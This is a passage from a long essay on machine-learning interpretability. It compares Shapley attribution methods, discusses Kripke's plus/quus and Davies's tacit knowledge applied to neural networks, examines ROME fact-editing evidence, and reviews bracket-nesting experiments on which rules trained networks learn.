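Critics of the observational form object that it can give credit to an unused input. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) propose an axiom called Dummy, which requires zero credit for any input that never changes the model's output, whatever the other inputs are. The observational credits for f(x) = x₁ break this axiom by giving credit to x₂. Shapley's own axioms include one with the same name, but *The Explanation Game* (2019) states it as a condition on players, where a player who adds nothing to any team gets nothing. In the observational game, x₂ does add something, since v({2}) is 0.8 and v(∅) is 0. The credits therefore satisfy Shapley's axiom for v but violate Dummy for f, which is the function people wanted to explain.

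Sundararajan and Najmi show that this also happens with real data. They trained a Lasso on the records of 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress. The model ignored seven of the ten inputs, but all seven received observational credit. They worry that an auditor checking whether a model ignores a protected trait could see such a credit and wrongly conclude that the model uses the trait. They also found that the observational form is hard to compute. If nobody else in the data shares any of a patient's exact values, there are no matching records to average over, and a calculation that uses only exact matches gives every input the same credit. One has to group similar patients, and the credits change with how loosely they are grouped.

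The interventional form has the opposite fault. It fills in the unknown entries without regard to the known ones, which creates patients who couldn't exist. *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning* (Watson, 2022) repeats an example from Giles Hooker and Lucas Mentch, in which a model with entries for sex and pregnancy would have to make predictions for pregnant men. The model wasn't trained on any such patients, so its predictions for them may be arbitrary, and the average includes them.

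Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, measured the errors in interventional explanations in a case where they knew the right answer. They generated records with 20 readings each. In a normal record, all the readings lay near 0 or all lay near 1, but in an outlier the first five lay near the opposite value from the rest. A detector learned to spot the outliers with perfect accuracy. A correct explanation should give the most credit to the first five readings, but a quarter of the interventional explanations failed to do this when the readings had little noise, and two thirds failed at the highest noise level. Far fewer observational explanations failed. The errors arose because the interventional method fills in readings from other records, and mixing readings from two normal records can produce something that looks like an outlier.

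In this test, "correct" means matching how the researchers built the outliers, which is a fact about the data, whereas the loan study measured success by the model's output. In each case, the form that did best was the one meant to capture what the test measured.

Impossible inputs can also be useful. Frye and colleagues point out that the observational form gives the same credits to any two models that agree on the data. They count this as an advantage, but if every tile in the data is a red square or a blue circle, observational credits can't distinguish a network that uses colour from one that uses shape. Interventional credits can, because the calculation also includes red circles and blue squares.

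Frye and colleagues see a danger in that sensitivity. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then adjusted it to reduce its dependence on the entry for sex. The adjusted network's interventional credit for sex was zero, but it made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data, so the zero was not proof of fairness. The observational credits were similar for the two networks.

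But they don't prove that the adjusted network works out a person's sex from the other entries. If men and women tend to have different jobs, sex would get observational credit even if the network used only occupation. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) quotes Jethani and colleagues as saying that observational credits reflect dependence on "the information communicated by each feature". The same information can reach the model through another input.

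### Does the purpose settle it?

Chen and colleagues answer both objections by saying that the choice depends on the explanation's purpose. An applicant who asks why the bank refused a loan wants to know about the bank's model, so the interventional form is better. A biologist looking for genes to test doesn't care which gene the Lasso happened to pick, so Dummy is the wrong requirement in that case.

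Watson makes a similar argument about interpretability methods in general. He says that everyone wants faithful explanations, but people rarely specify whether they mean faithful to the model or to the process that generated the data. In his example, a model diagnoses a patient called Jack with a rare disease, although Jack has no symptoms. Jack needs an explanation of the model if he suspects that it misdiagnosed him because of his race, but if his doctor trusts the diagnosis and wants to know what is happening in his body, she needs an explanation of his biology. Watson thinks that once people state their purpose, there is no longer a dispute about which kind of faithfulness is right.

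The ambiguity Watson describes is easy to find. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023), a review, defines its subject as the search for insights into "data, the learned model, or the model output". Even Watson misreports the asthma story. He says the researchers found the pattern by looking closely at a neural network, but they found it in other models.

The purpose does seem to decide between the two forms, but the observational form may not serve every purpose that concerns the world. One reason is that its credits still divide up the model's predictions, not the real outcomes. Frye and colleagues show that these credits describe how the inputs relate to the outcome in the limit where the model's predicted probabilities match the true ones. If the model is poor, its credits may not describe that relationship.

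Even a perfect model leaves a problem, which Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, illustrate with a blood test. A patient eats breakfast before a glucose test for diabetes. Their simplified formula for the reading is

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

where diabetes is 1 or 0 and has nothing to do with breakfast. Suppose the reading is 130. After a breakfast with 20 units of carbohydrate, the formula gives an average of 133 for a diabetic, so the patient probably has diabetes. After 100 units, it gives an average of 125 for a healthy person, so the patient is probably fine. A good predictor will therefore lower the risk as carbohydrates go up, and the observational credits show large breakfasts counting against diabetes. They are true to the data. But someone looking for causes might conclude that a big breakfast protects people.

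The leukaemia study couldn't run into this problem because the genes caused the simulated response, whereas the glucose reading is an effect of the disease. Martin and Haufe conclude that data alone can't correct such mistakes. In their version of the Shapley value, the analyst supplies a diagram of what causes what, and breakfast gets no credit. Watson partly anticipates them by saying that discovery requires a causal model of the system as well as the conditional form.

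"True to the data" is ambiguous even for someone who doesn't care about causes. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, separate several things that people mean when they call an input irrelevant:

- The model's output never changes with it.
- It has no statistical relation to the outcome.
- It adds no information about the outcome once the other inputs are known.
- Leaving it out doesn't make the best achievable predictions worse.
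- Changing it in the world wouldn't change the outcome.

In the breakfast example, carbohydrates have no relation to diabetes on their own but add information once the glucose reading is known. By contrast, in the model f(x) = x₁, if the outcome really is x₁, x₂ is correlated with the outcome but adds nothing once x₁ is known. Observational Shapley values give credit to both carbohydrates and x₂, so an analyst can't use them to determine which kind of relevance an input has. Raskutti and colleagues prove that some of these notions coincide under special conditions. For example, the correlational and causal notions of irrelevance coincide when an experimenter assigns the input at random. Otherwise, they say, researchers shouldn't substitute one method for another, or test them against each other, unless they know that both have the same target.

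Claims about the model also need to distinguish a single fitted model from the learning procedure that produced it. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for measuring the importance of inputs, makes this distinction. Studying the procedure usually requires training the model again on different samples and measuring how much the resulting models rely on each input. Even if networks trained on pneumonia records usually relied on the asthma entry, the particular networks from the 1990s might not have.

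Common practice is split between the two forms. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the observational form "standard" in the field and sets the interventional form aside. A few months later, *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that widely used tools such as TreeSHAP now use the interventional form by default. Someone who learns about Shapley values from the first paper and then runs TreeSHAP could easily mistake a fact about the model for a fact about the data. Sarpong and Commey think the choice of v(S) often matters more than any other. They want researchers to report the assumptions behind their credits, and they offer a ten-item checklist for doing so.

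### The same credits from different networks

Both forms depend only on the model's outputs and the distribution of its inputs. Two networks that return the same output for every input therefore get the same credits, however they work inside. Researchers often list this property, called implementation invariance, as a virtue of an attribution method. It also means that neither form can establish a claim on the semantic reading. If x₁ gets an interventional credit of 1, something in the network must carry information from x₁ to the output, but the credit doesn't show which internal states carry it or what they encode.

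Suppose one network computes f(x) = x₁ by copying x₁ to the output. A second network computes the same function with two neurons. One computes x₁ + x₂, the other copies x₂, and the network subtracts the second from the first. For the input (1, 1), x₁ and x₂ get interventional credits of 1 and 0 in both networks, and observational credits of 0.6 and 0.4. But the second network's output depends on the neuron that copies x₂. If researchers held that neuron at zero, the network would return 2 instead of 1. The observational credit of 0.4 for x₂ isn't evidence of this neuron, because x₂ gets the same credit in the first network, which has no such neuron.

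## When is a rule in the network, and not only in our description of it?

The copying network and the two-neuron network always give the same answers, so someone who saw only the answers could describe either network with either procedure. Philosophers debated the same problem about people decades before anyone could look inside a trained network.

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky proposed that speakers know the rules of their grammar and that this knowledge guides what they say, although most can't state the rules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* quotes Robert Matthews's summary of the usual view, that a speaker has "an explicit internal representation of these rules and principles" and uses it to speak and understand. W. V. Quine objected in 1970 and, as Budding (2025) puts the objection in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, if many sets of rules adequately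 describe a speaker's behaviour and the speaker explicitly represents none of them, what makes one set the one that guides the speaker?

One linguist might say that an English speaker puts "an" before vowel sounds, and another that the speaker has memorised which words take "an". An invented word such as "olp" would help to decide between these explanations. But no word could decide between the rules "say 'an' before a vowel sound, otherwise 'a'" and "say 'a' before a consonant sound, otherwise 'an'", because they always give the same answer. If only one of these rules guides the speaker, the difference must lie in how the speaker arrives at the answer.

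We usually ignore this problem with other people. When a child points to where somebody will look for cookies, we assume that the child worked it out roughly as an adult would. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, argues that such inferences depend on our knowing from biology that children's brains resemble those of adults. We have no such knowledge about language models, which learn from vastly more text and have a different physical makeup. He therefore objects to treating GPT-4's good results on tests designed for people as evidence of the same abilities.

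### Plus and quus

The rules for "a" and "an" agree on every word. Saul Kripke, in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, used rules that agree only on the cases so far. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, retell his example. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 plus 57, this person says 125. A sceptic replies that the person's past use of "plus" fits another operation equally well, called quus:

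x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

So 68 quus 57 is 5. The sceptic accepts that 68 + 57 is 125, but asks what makes it true that this person meant addition by "plus", since every answer they have ever given is also correct under quus. More practice wouldn't help, because even after a million sums there would be a largest number used so far, and someone could define a version of quus that starts to differ from addition just above it.

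One answer is that the person was disposed to say 125 all along. Barman and colleagues reply that the same question then arises about the disposition, because we would need to know that it was for plus and not for quus. The reply is less convincing for a network. Its weights fix what it will return for inputs that nobody has tried, so we can give it 68 and 57. We can't run it on every number, but we can examine how it adds. If it treats each digit the same way and carries as needed, a version of quus with a very high threshold would require an extra part that detects large numbers, and researchers could look for that part.

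Examining the weights wouldn't fully solve Kripke's problem. If the network returned 5, we could use the weights to explain why, but not to determine whether 5 was a mistake, because 5 is wrong for addition and correct for quus. On Kripke's own solution, as Barman and colleagues describe it, an answer is correct because it survives a community's practice of correcting its members. They add that we can't learn from this practice what capacity produces the answers. We have to study a network's mechanism to find out what capacity it uses.

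### Can a harder test find the rule?

Barman and colleagues think that Kripke's argument should change how researchers test language models. Success on inputs unlike the training data adds only a few more cases, which many rules will also fit. Failures are more informative. In their experiments, models trained on addition up to some number of digits were almost always right within that range, but their accuracy collapsed beyond it. Many of the six remedies they examined from the literature extended the range, some considerably, but none removed the collapse. A network that adds correctly up to some length and then goes wrong computes a function of the same kind as quus, which Kripke invented for his argument.

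An alternative is to ask whether a model can form a general rule and then apply it. In one problem, Janet's birds produce 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to produce a formula for her daily income, (a − b − c)d. It then has to apply its own formula to a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each, which gives $3,485.

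On 214 such pairs, two models from the Qwen3 family solved almost the same share of the second problems directly, 91.6% for the larger and 90.2% for the smaller, but when they had to use their own formulas, the larger one got 86.9% right and the smaller one 72.0%. These scores fell to 43.5% and 30.4% with much larger numbers. The larger model had found the correct formula for 191 of the problems, and it answered 181 of these correctly with ordinary numbers but only 90 with the large ones.

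That last result depends on both knowing the formula and calculating accurately, since a person who knows the formula may still multiply large numbers badly. A test of repeated addition has the same problem. Barman and colleagues gave each model an explicit procedure: add the last digits and the carry, write down the resulting digit, remove the last digits, and repeat until nothing is left. The larger Qwen3 model got 90% of five-digit sums right and 39% of 35-digit sums. A constant rate of slips per digit would give 0.9⁷, or about 48%, at 35 digits, which isn't far from 39%. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to zero, when a constant rate of slips would have left it at about 25%. Occasional slips could therefore explain most of the decline in the Qwen3 model, but not in the Llama model.

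The written steps are stronger evidence. At five digits, only 24 of the Qwen3 model's 90 correct sums came with a correct record of every step, so the model probably reached many of the others in some other way. But written steps are also outputs, and they may not match what happens inside the model. Success on these tests would still be a finite record, so Kripke's argument would apply to it as much as to the tests that Barman and colleagues criticise. The models they discuss by name are open ones from 2024 and 2025, so we can infer little from the scores about the strongest systems of late 2026.

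### Davies's three grades

In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies tried to say what it would take for a network to know a rule that nobody can find written down inside it. He distinguished three grades of knowledge. The weakest is conformity, in which the outputs match the rule. The strongest is explicit representation, in which the system stores a statement of the rule and consults it. Budding gives the example of Cyc, an older AI system with a database of human-written statements. When asked for the capital of France, such a system answers "Paris" because it retrieves the statement "Paris is the capital of France".

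Tacit knowledge comes between these two. The system has an internal structure that corresponds to the rule and produces the behaviour, but it stores no statement of the rule. People disagree about whether to call this knowledge, because someone can follow a rule of syntax without having the concepts to state it, and may be able to use it only for forming sentences, whereas an ordinary belief can be used in all kinds of reasoning. Budding sets this dispute aside and asks only whether the structure exists, which is also the main question about a rule that a network "has learned".

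She illustrates Davies's three conditions with a network that reads sentences about tourist sights and completes them with "Paris" or "Berlin":

- **Semantic description.** People can describe the inputs and outputs as being about something. Several sentences can then count as one type, for example because they all concern where the Eiffel Tower is, even though the words differ.
- **Causal systematicity.** One part of the network, which Davies calls a "causal common factor", takes part in producing the answer for every sentence of that type. Another does the same for sentences about the Brandenburg Gate.
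- **Syntactic structure.** The sentences of one type share some property inside the network, such as a unit that is active whenever the Eiffel Tower comes up, and this property switches on the common factor. "Syntactic" here has nothing to do with grammar. It refers to the physical properties of an input that determine what it causes.

Causal systematicity matters most, because it distinguishes networks that give the same answers. Suppose one network has a single component for the Eiffel Tower, while another has memorised a separate answer for every sentence. An experimenter changes the first network's component so that it produces "Berlin", and changes just one of the second network's memorised answers to "Berlin".

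| Sentence to complete | Both networks before | Shared component, after | Memorised list, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is located in … | Paris | Berlin | Berlin |
| To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to … | Paris | Berlin | Paris |
| The Eiffel Tower is the main attraction in … | Paris | Berlin | Paris |
| The Sacré Coeur is located in … | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| The Brandenburg Gate is located in … | Berlin | Berlin | Berlin |

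Davies and, before him, Gareth Evans held that experiments on the inside of a system could reveal its causal structure. Budding takes this as an answer to Quine. Such experiments can distinguish even between the rules about "a" and "an". If a network outputs "an" because a component responds to vowel sounds, removing that component should make it output "a" before every word. If the component instead responds to consonant sounds and triggers "a", removing it should make the network output "an" before every word.

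Davies defines systematicity relative to a pattern, so a claim about tacit knowledge has to specify a pattern. A network with one component for all Parisian sights would be systematic with respect to "sights in Paris", but not with respect to the Eiffel Tower alone, because changing that component would also change where the network places the Sacré Coeur. The memorising network isn't systematic with respect to either pattern.

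By Davies's standard, a single weight can amount to tacit knowledge of a rule. In the tile network that uses only shape, the weight of 1 from the shape entry helps to produce the yes for every square tile. With that weight set to zero, the network rejects all squares. The square tiles also share a shape entry of 1, which engages the weight. So by this standard the network tacitly knows that squares are positive. Davies doesn't require the common factor, here the weight, to stand for anything, so there doesn't have to be a state that means "squares are positive". The colour network has no part that depends on shape, so it lacks this knowledge even though it gets every tile in the box right.

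### Do distributed networks have the right structure?

Davies doubted that larger networks could meet his conditions. In a distributed network, a word corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and the pattern varies with the context. The word "coffee" might produce slightly different patterns in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If the inputs about coffee don't all share an exact pattern, nothing guarantees that they engage the same component. The network then fails the condition of syntactic structure, and Davies thought it would therefore fail the condition of causal systematicity too.

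Schröder (1998), in *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought*, found this result counterintuitive because it puts distributed networks in the same class as look-up tables. The two seem different because a trained network often gives the right answer for a new sentence, while a table has no answer for a sentence that isn't in it. Schröder concluded that Davies's account of causal systematicity needed to change.

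Budding keeps that condition and relaxes the one on syntactic structure. Modern language models first turn each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding, which can be thought of as a point in a space with many dimensions. Words with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so their points are close together. Budding argues that inputs with similar meanings don't need to share an identical property, as long as the model places them near each other and therefore processes them in the same way.

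Her argument needs more than the embedding layer. In GPT-type models, that layer gives "coffee" the same embedding in both phrases, apart from information about its position, and only later layers add information from the context. So the coffee example is less of a problem than Davies thought, at least at the input. A harder case is a description that shares no important word with the original, such as "the iron landmark that Gustave Eiffel's company built". If the model treats this description like "the Eiffel Tower", later layers must have linked the two.

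Embeddings can also be more or less close to each other. The Eiffel Tower and the Brandenburg Gate are both famous landmarks in European capitals, so their embeddings may be fairly close too, yet the model has to answer differently for each. We can't tell from the distances alone which inputs go through the same component. Budding acknowledges that it is hard to confirm that similar inputs follow identical pathways, and she relies on experiments that change a model's internals.

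### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Her main evidence comes from a 2022 study by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who looked for the places where a language model stores facts. They used a method called causal tracing. They began with a sentence that the model completed correctly, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", and corrupted the activations until it no longer answered "Paris". Then they restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones brought the right answer back. Certain activations in the middle layers turned out to be important. They belonged to the model's MLP modules, which process each word's activations separately. (Other modules, called attention layers, combine information from different words.)

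Meng and colleagues suggested that these modules work like a memory with keys and values. The activations that arrive for "Eiffel Tower" are a key, and the module returns a value that carries information about the tower, including its location. To test this, they changed the weights so that the same key would return a new value, one chosen to make the model say "Rome". They called the method rank-one model editing, or ROME. A rank-one change to a weight matrix W has a simple form:

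W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)uᵀ, where uᵀk* = 1

Here k* is the key for the Eiffel Tower and v* is the new value. Before the edit, the module returns Wk* for this key. Afterwards it returns v*, because the added term equals the difference between them. For any other key k, the output shifts by (uᵀk)(v* − Wk*). If a paraphrase produces nearly the same key, uᵀk is close to 1 and the paraphrase also gets the new value. The value for a sentence about another building hardly changes if its key makes uᵀk close to 0.

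After an edit, the model gave the new answer to the edited sentence and usually to paraphrases of it, while its answers about unrelated things mostly stayed the same. When the model was edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, for example, it would mention passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. Budding concludes that the model largely behaves as a causally systematic one would, and that its MLP modules act as "a kind of causal common factor", though she calls the evidence preliminary.

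The pattern looks like the one for the shared component in the table, but ROME could produce it without a shared component, because it installs a new answer rather than altering a component that produced the old one. Suppose an engineer takes the network with the memorised list and adds a device in front of it that makes the network say "Rome" whenever the device detects "Eiffel Tower", whatever the list contains. All three Eiffel Tower sentences now get the new answer, and the other two keep their old ones. The experiment seems to show causal systematicity, even though the original network had three separate entries.

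ROME could work in a similar way. It changes the module at the last word of the subject. Here that word is "Tower", which appears in every sentence that names the Eiffel Tower. If those sentences produce similar keys at that word, they will all pick up the new value. This shows that the sentences have something in common at that point in the model, but not that they had all been getting "Paris" from that module.

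In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues reproduced the results of Meng and colleagues, as Budding reports, and then found that edits in other places worked about as well. So causal tracing may identify a module that carries a fact without identifying the best place to edit it. If edits in several places can all make the model output "Rome", the success of an edit in one place is weak evidence that the fact was stored there.

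Budding accepts that causal tracing might not reliably locate the common factor. She suggests that networks may spread a fact over several layers that do similar work, in which case a method that looks for a single layer would find only part of the structure. There could then still be a common factor, but the claim that there is one would be harder to test. If any collection of parts can count as one factor, even the memorised list has a factor for the Eiffel Tower, made up of its three entries. To rule that out, a researcher would have to show that the same parts contribute to every answer, for example by disabling them one at a time and checking whether the network does worse on every sentence about the Eiffel Tower.

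The two measures that Budding cites also leave out many consequences of an edit. One checks sentences with the same meaning, and the other checks sentences that should be unaffected. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model should also place it in Italy and leave it out of a list of sights in Paris. A model could pass both checks and still put the tower on that list. This would suggest that the edit had changed a link from "Eiffel Tower" to "Rome" but not whatever else the model uses to reason about the city. Budding also worries that an edit may disturb more than anyone intended, because the same units in a network often take part in several unrelated decisions.

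Meng and colleagues edited an early generation of models, including GPT-J. Budding expects newer models to have tacit knowledge too because they perform better. But Davies distinguishes conformity from tacit knowledge, and better performance alone doesn't show that a model has the latter.

### Rules without a state of their own

So far we have looked for a part of a network that corresponds to a rule. In his essay "Styles of Mental Representation", the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system can represent something without having any such part. He was arguing against the slogan "no computation without representation", the assumption that a system that models something must contain an explicit item that stands for it, as a cell in a spreadsheet stands for a price. Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, applies Dennett's argument to neural networks in *The ‘strong’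 feature hypothesis could be wrong*.

Smith explains the alternative with chess. Even if a player has an internal picture of the board, the player must still decide how a knight can move on it, which is almost the same problem as deciding how it can move on the real board. If every decision required looking up another representation, the process would never end, so at some point the player has to act without consulting one. A network could therefore have a collection of circuits and rough heuristics that together make it move knights correctly, while no part of it explicitly represents the rule. In Dennett's terms, the network represents the rule tacitly.

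This regress shows that a system must apply some rules without looking them up, but not which ones or how many. A chess network could still have an explicit state for the knight's move and use a tacit rule to apply it. We would have to examine the network to find out.

Smith uses the argument against the claim that networks represent the things they use as directions in the space of their activations. On the weak version of this claim, networks represent some or many of these things as directions, and he thinks the evidence for this is good. On the strong version, they represent all or nearly all of them this way. Many researchers also assume that each direction has one simple meaning, which people can work out by looking at the inputs that activate it. If the strong version and this assumption were both true, a large enough dictionary of directions would describe everything the network does,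 including its learned rules.

His objections to the second assumption don't depend on Dennett. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and a network might represent one with a direction. But the counter wouldn't correspond to anything in the input or output, so a researcher who only looked at which inputs activated it would have trouble understanding it. Even a direction that is active for Arabic text might depend only on the letters or might respond to grammar as well, and we would have to study what feeds into it to know which.

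A larger dictionary can also obscure how a network represents its inputs. A network might represent three colours and three shapes with six directions and combine them as needed. A sparse autoencoder with room for more directions might learn a separate one for each of the nine combinations, such as "red square" and "blue circle". The longer list would fit the activations well, but it would hide the fact that the network treats colour and shape separately.

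Smith gives the example of AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Suppose it prefers one move to another because a search 200 moves deep gave better results for the first. It must represent the decision somewhere, but it may not explicitly represent the reason anywhere. Smith offers the example only as proof that such tacit computation is possible. It isn't direct evidence about learned weights, because programmers wrote AlphaZero's search procedure, and Smith says he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model.

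The strong claim is hard to test. One reader of the post pointed out that present methods may not distinguish a network that doesn't represent everything as directions from one that does but uses directions people can't interpret. The same reader had helped test whether adding a direction to a model's activations would push its behaviour towards a chosen concept. For many concepts this didn't work well, which the reader took as weak evidence against the strong claim. Smith replied that the strong claim seems to predict that a large enough sparse autoencoder will settle on one true set of directions. As far as he knew, nobody had found evidence of this, even in toy models.

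Finding a direction for a rule, and showing that the network uses it, is good evidence that the network represents the rule explicitly. But failing to find one is poor evidence that the network hasn't learned the rule, because it may have learned the rule without representing it explicitly. Similarly, a bacterium behaves as though it had the goal of spreading its genes, though no part of it needs to represent that goal. Smith is therefore sceptical of a proposed safety strategy of listing all of a model's features and checking whether any is dangerous.

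Dennett's notion of tacit representation is also more permissive than Davies's notion of tacit knowledge. Suppose a chess network has separate heuristics for knights near the edge of the board and knights in the centre, and together they always allow the right moves. Changing the heuristic for the centre would not affect moves near the edge. On Dennett's view, the network could still tacitly represent how knights move. On Davies's view, it would have tacit knowledge of two narrower rules, one for each region, and would merely conform to the general rule.

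## Do the training data settle which rule was learned?

There are 16 strings of four brackets, and six of them have two opening and two closing brackets. Two of those six, `(())` and `()()`, are properly nested, meaning that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones as you read from the left. Suppose someone trains a network to answer yes to the two nested strings and no to the ten with unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and leaves the other four out of the training data.

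| Strings | Training label | Counting rule | Nesting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())`, `()()` | yes | yes | yes |
| The ten with unequal numbers, such as `((()` | no | no | no |
| `())(`, `)(()`, `)()(`, `))((` | left out | yes | no |

The counting rule accepts any string with as many closing brackets as opening ones, and the nesting rule also requires proper nesting. Both score perfectly on the 12 training strings. Kripke's quus similarly agrees with addition on all past calculations, but here we can list every case that separates the rules. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label the four missing strings, all compatible with the training labels, so the data don't narrow the options to these two rules. Another of the 16 accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and starts with an opening one, so it accepts `())(` and rejects the other three missing strings.

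### What 270 networks learned

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, ran this experiment on a larger scale, with strings of up to 40 brackets. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on 200,000 strings. Half of the strings were properly nested, and half had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The networks had one, two or three layers and differed in width and weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step. For each combination of settings, they trained 15 networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training strings.

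All 270 networks got at least 99% of new strings that resembled the training strings right. Li and colleagues then tested them on 1,000 strings with equal numbers but bad nesting. A network that follows the counting rule should accept all of these, and one that follows the nesting rule should reject them all.

| Layers | Networks | Accepted all 1,000 | Followed the first bracket | Rejected at least 90% |
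|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 18 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 0 | 13 |

The counts are less clear-cut than Li and colleagues' conclusion that following a rule is all or nothing, which they base on clusters in a plot of the networks' answers. The last three columns leave out 158 networks. Some of these came close to a rule (another 15 three-layer networks accepted more than 90% of the test strings), but even by the researchers' looser standard, only 53% of the networks came within 20 percentage points of either rule and stayed there. Just three rejected all 1,000 strings. So a report that one of these networks "learned the nesting rule" usually means that most of its answers matched the rule.

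The 18 networks in the first-bracket column accepted a badly nested string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. They can't have used only that test on the training strings, because it misclassifies about half of those with unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Li and colleagues suspect that these networks learned the shortcut early and later learned to suppress it, but only on strings like the training ones. The outputs also fit the odd rule above, which accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and starts with an opening bracket. That rule requires no suppression. We would have to examine the networks' internals or training history to decide between these descriptions.

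### Inductive bias

All these networks fitted the same training strings, so the strings can't be the reason some ended up counting and others nesting. The rule a network learns also depends on *inductive bias*, the tendency of a learning procedure to arrive at some of the rules that fit its data more often than others.

The tile network from earlier is small enough to show how this works. Its score is w₁·red + w₂·square, and ordinary training changes the weights after each tile by

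Δw₁ = η · (label − score) · red

Δw₂ = η · (label − score) · square

where η is a small step size. For a red square, both entries are 1, so both weights change by the same amount. For a blue circle, both entries are 0 and neither weight changes. Training therefore brings the sum w₁ + w₂ to 1 but never alters the difference w₁ − w₂. A network that starts at (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), the mixed network. One that starts at (0.8, −0.2) ends at (1, 0) and uses only colour, and one that starts at (−0.2, 0.8) ends at (0, 1) and uses only shape. The box of tiles fixes the sum, and the starting weights fix the rest. With weight decay, the difference shrinks at every step, so all three networks end up close to the mixed one.

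The bracket networks are too complicated for such a calculation, but Li and colleagues could measure which settings mattered. Depth mattered greatly, as the table shows, while the number of attention heads per layer made no significant difference. With weight decay, every one-layer network learned to count. Weight decay also pushed three-layer networks towards counting, but it pushed two-layer networks towards nesting. This is hard to reconcile with the common idea that training favours the simplest rule, since the simplest rule would have to change with the network's depth. Chance also mattered, since for some settings, changing only the starting weights or only the order of the strings changed a network's score on the badly nested strings by more than 90 percentage points.

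The researchers also trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory. Every LSTM rejected more than 60% of the badly nested strings, and none learned the counting rule. The LSTMs had about 250,000 adjustable numbers and the transformers at most 153,000, so size may have contributed to the difference in results. But other studies have also found that LSTMs tend to learn hierarchical rules.

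A finished network can be a poor guide to the bias that produced it. Naomi Saphra, one of the researchers on the bracket study, argued in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023) that a feature found at the end of training may be left over from an earlier stage, like the human tailbone. She recommends repeating any analysis on copies of the network saved during training. In the bracket study, many one-layer networks that finished by counting had earlier gone through a phase in which their scores matched the first-bracket shortcut, and the copies saved during such phases almost always followed the first bracket. This supports the idea that the shortcut is a leftover, but it doesn't prove that the 18 networks still contained a separate part for it.

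### Signs of a rule inside the network

Li and colleagues wanted to predict how a network would treat badly nested strings without testing it on any. They looked at its attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine how much each position in the input contributes to a later step. Each head gives every bracket a weight at the end of the string, where the network produces its answer.

In `())(`, the third bracket violates nesting because by then two brackets have closed and only one has opened. The researchers called a head hierarchical if its weights separated violations from other positions on at least 80% of the relevant strings. They used only strings like the training ones for this test. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head went on to reject more than half of the badly nested strings. About a third of the networks that rejected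 more than half had no hierarchical head.

A predictor based on the presence of such a head had a 0.85 chance of ranking a nesting network above a non-nesting one, when tested on networks not used to fit it. A predictor based only on depth, width and weight decay did better, at 0.95. But for combinations of depth and weight decay absent from the networks used to fit the predictors, the settings barely beat chance, at 0.54, while the heads still gave 0.73. So an internal sign helps most when nobody yet knows the inductive bias of the settings in use.

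These signs need not help produce the behaviour they predict. Li and colleagues made every head spread its attention evenly, which removed any tracking of violations. Networks with heads that had consistently given more weight to violations then rejected fewer badly nested strings, as one would expect if those heads had been supporting the nesting rule. Networks with "sign-matching" heads, which give more weight to violations only if the string ends on one, rejected more badly nested strings, so attention had been weakening the nesting behaviour.

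However, the reversal appeared only when the researchers classified heads by what they did on badly nested strings. When they classified them by what they did on ordinary strings, which is what the prediction uses, spreading the attention tended to weaken nesting for both types. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ordinary strings switched to favouring violations on the badly nested ones. The study shows that a head can be associated with a rule and still work against it, but the heads that did so are not quite the same as the ones used for the prediction.

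A second experiment used English questions. From "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", a network had to produce "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" In every training example, the auxiliary verb that had to move was both the first one in the sentence and the one in the main clause, so the examples fit both a rule that moves the first auxiliary and a rule that moves the main one. The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", and moving the first gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

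Li and colleagues analysed 79 networks with the same architecture and settings that differed essentially only in their random seeds. All got the training-like sentences right. In 59 of them, at least one attention head concentrated on the main auxiliary, and 76% of these 59 favoured the main-clause rule on the new sentences. Such a head was present in 85% of all the networks that favoured the rule, so about 53 of the 79 favoured it. Guessing "main clause" every time would have been right for 67% of the networks, so knowing whether a network has such a head improves the forecast only modestly. Removing the heads' attention patterns changed the results by less than one percentage point on average. These heads carry information about the main clause, but the experiment gives no evidence that the networks use it.

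### A hidden rule that the network didn't find

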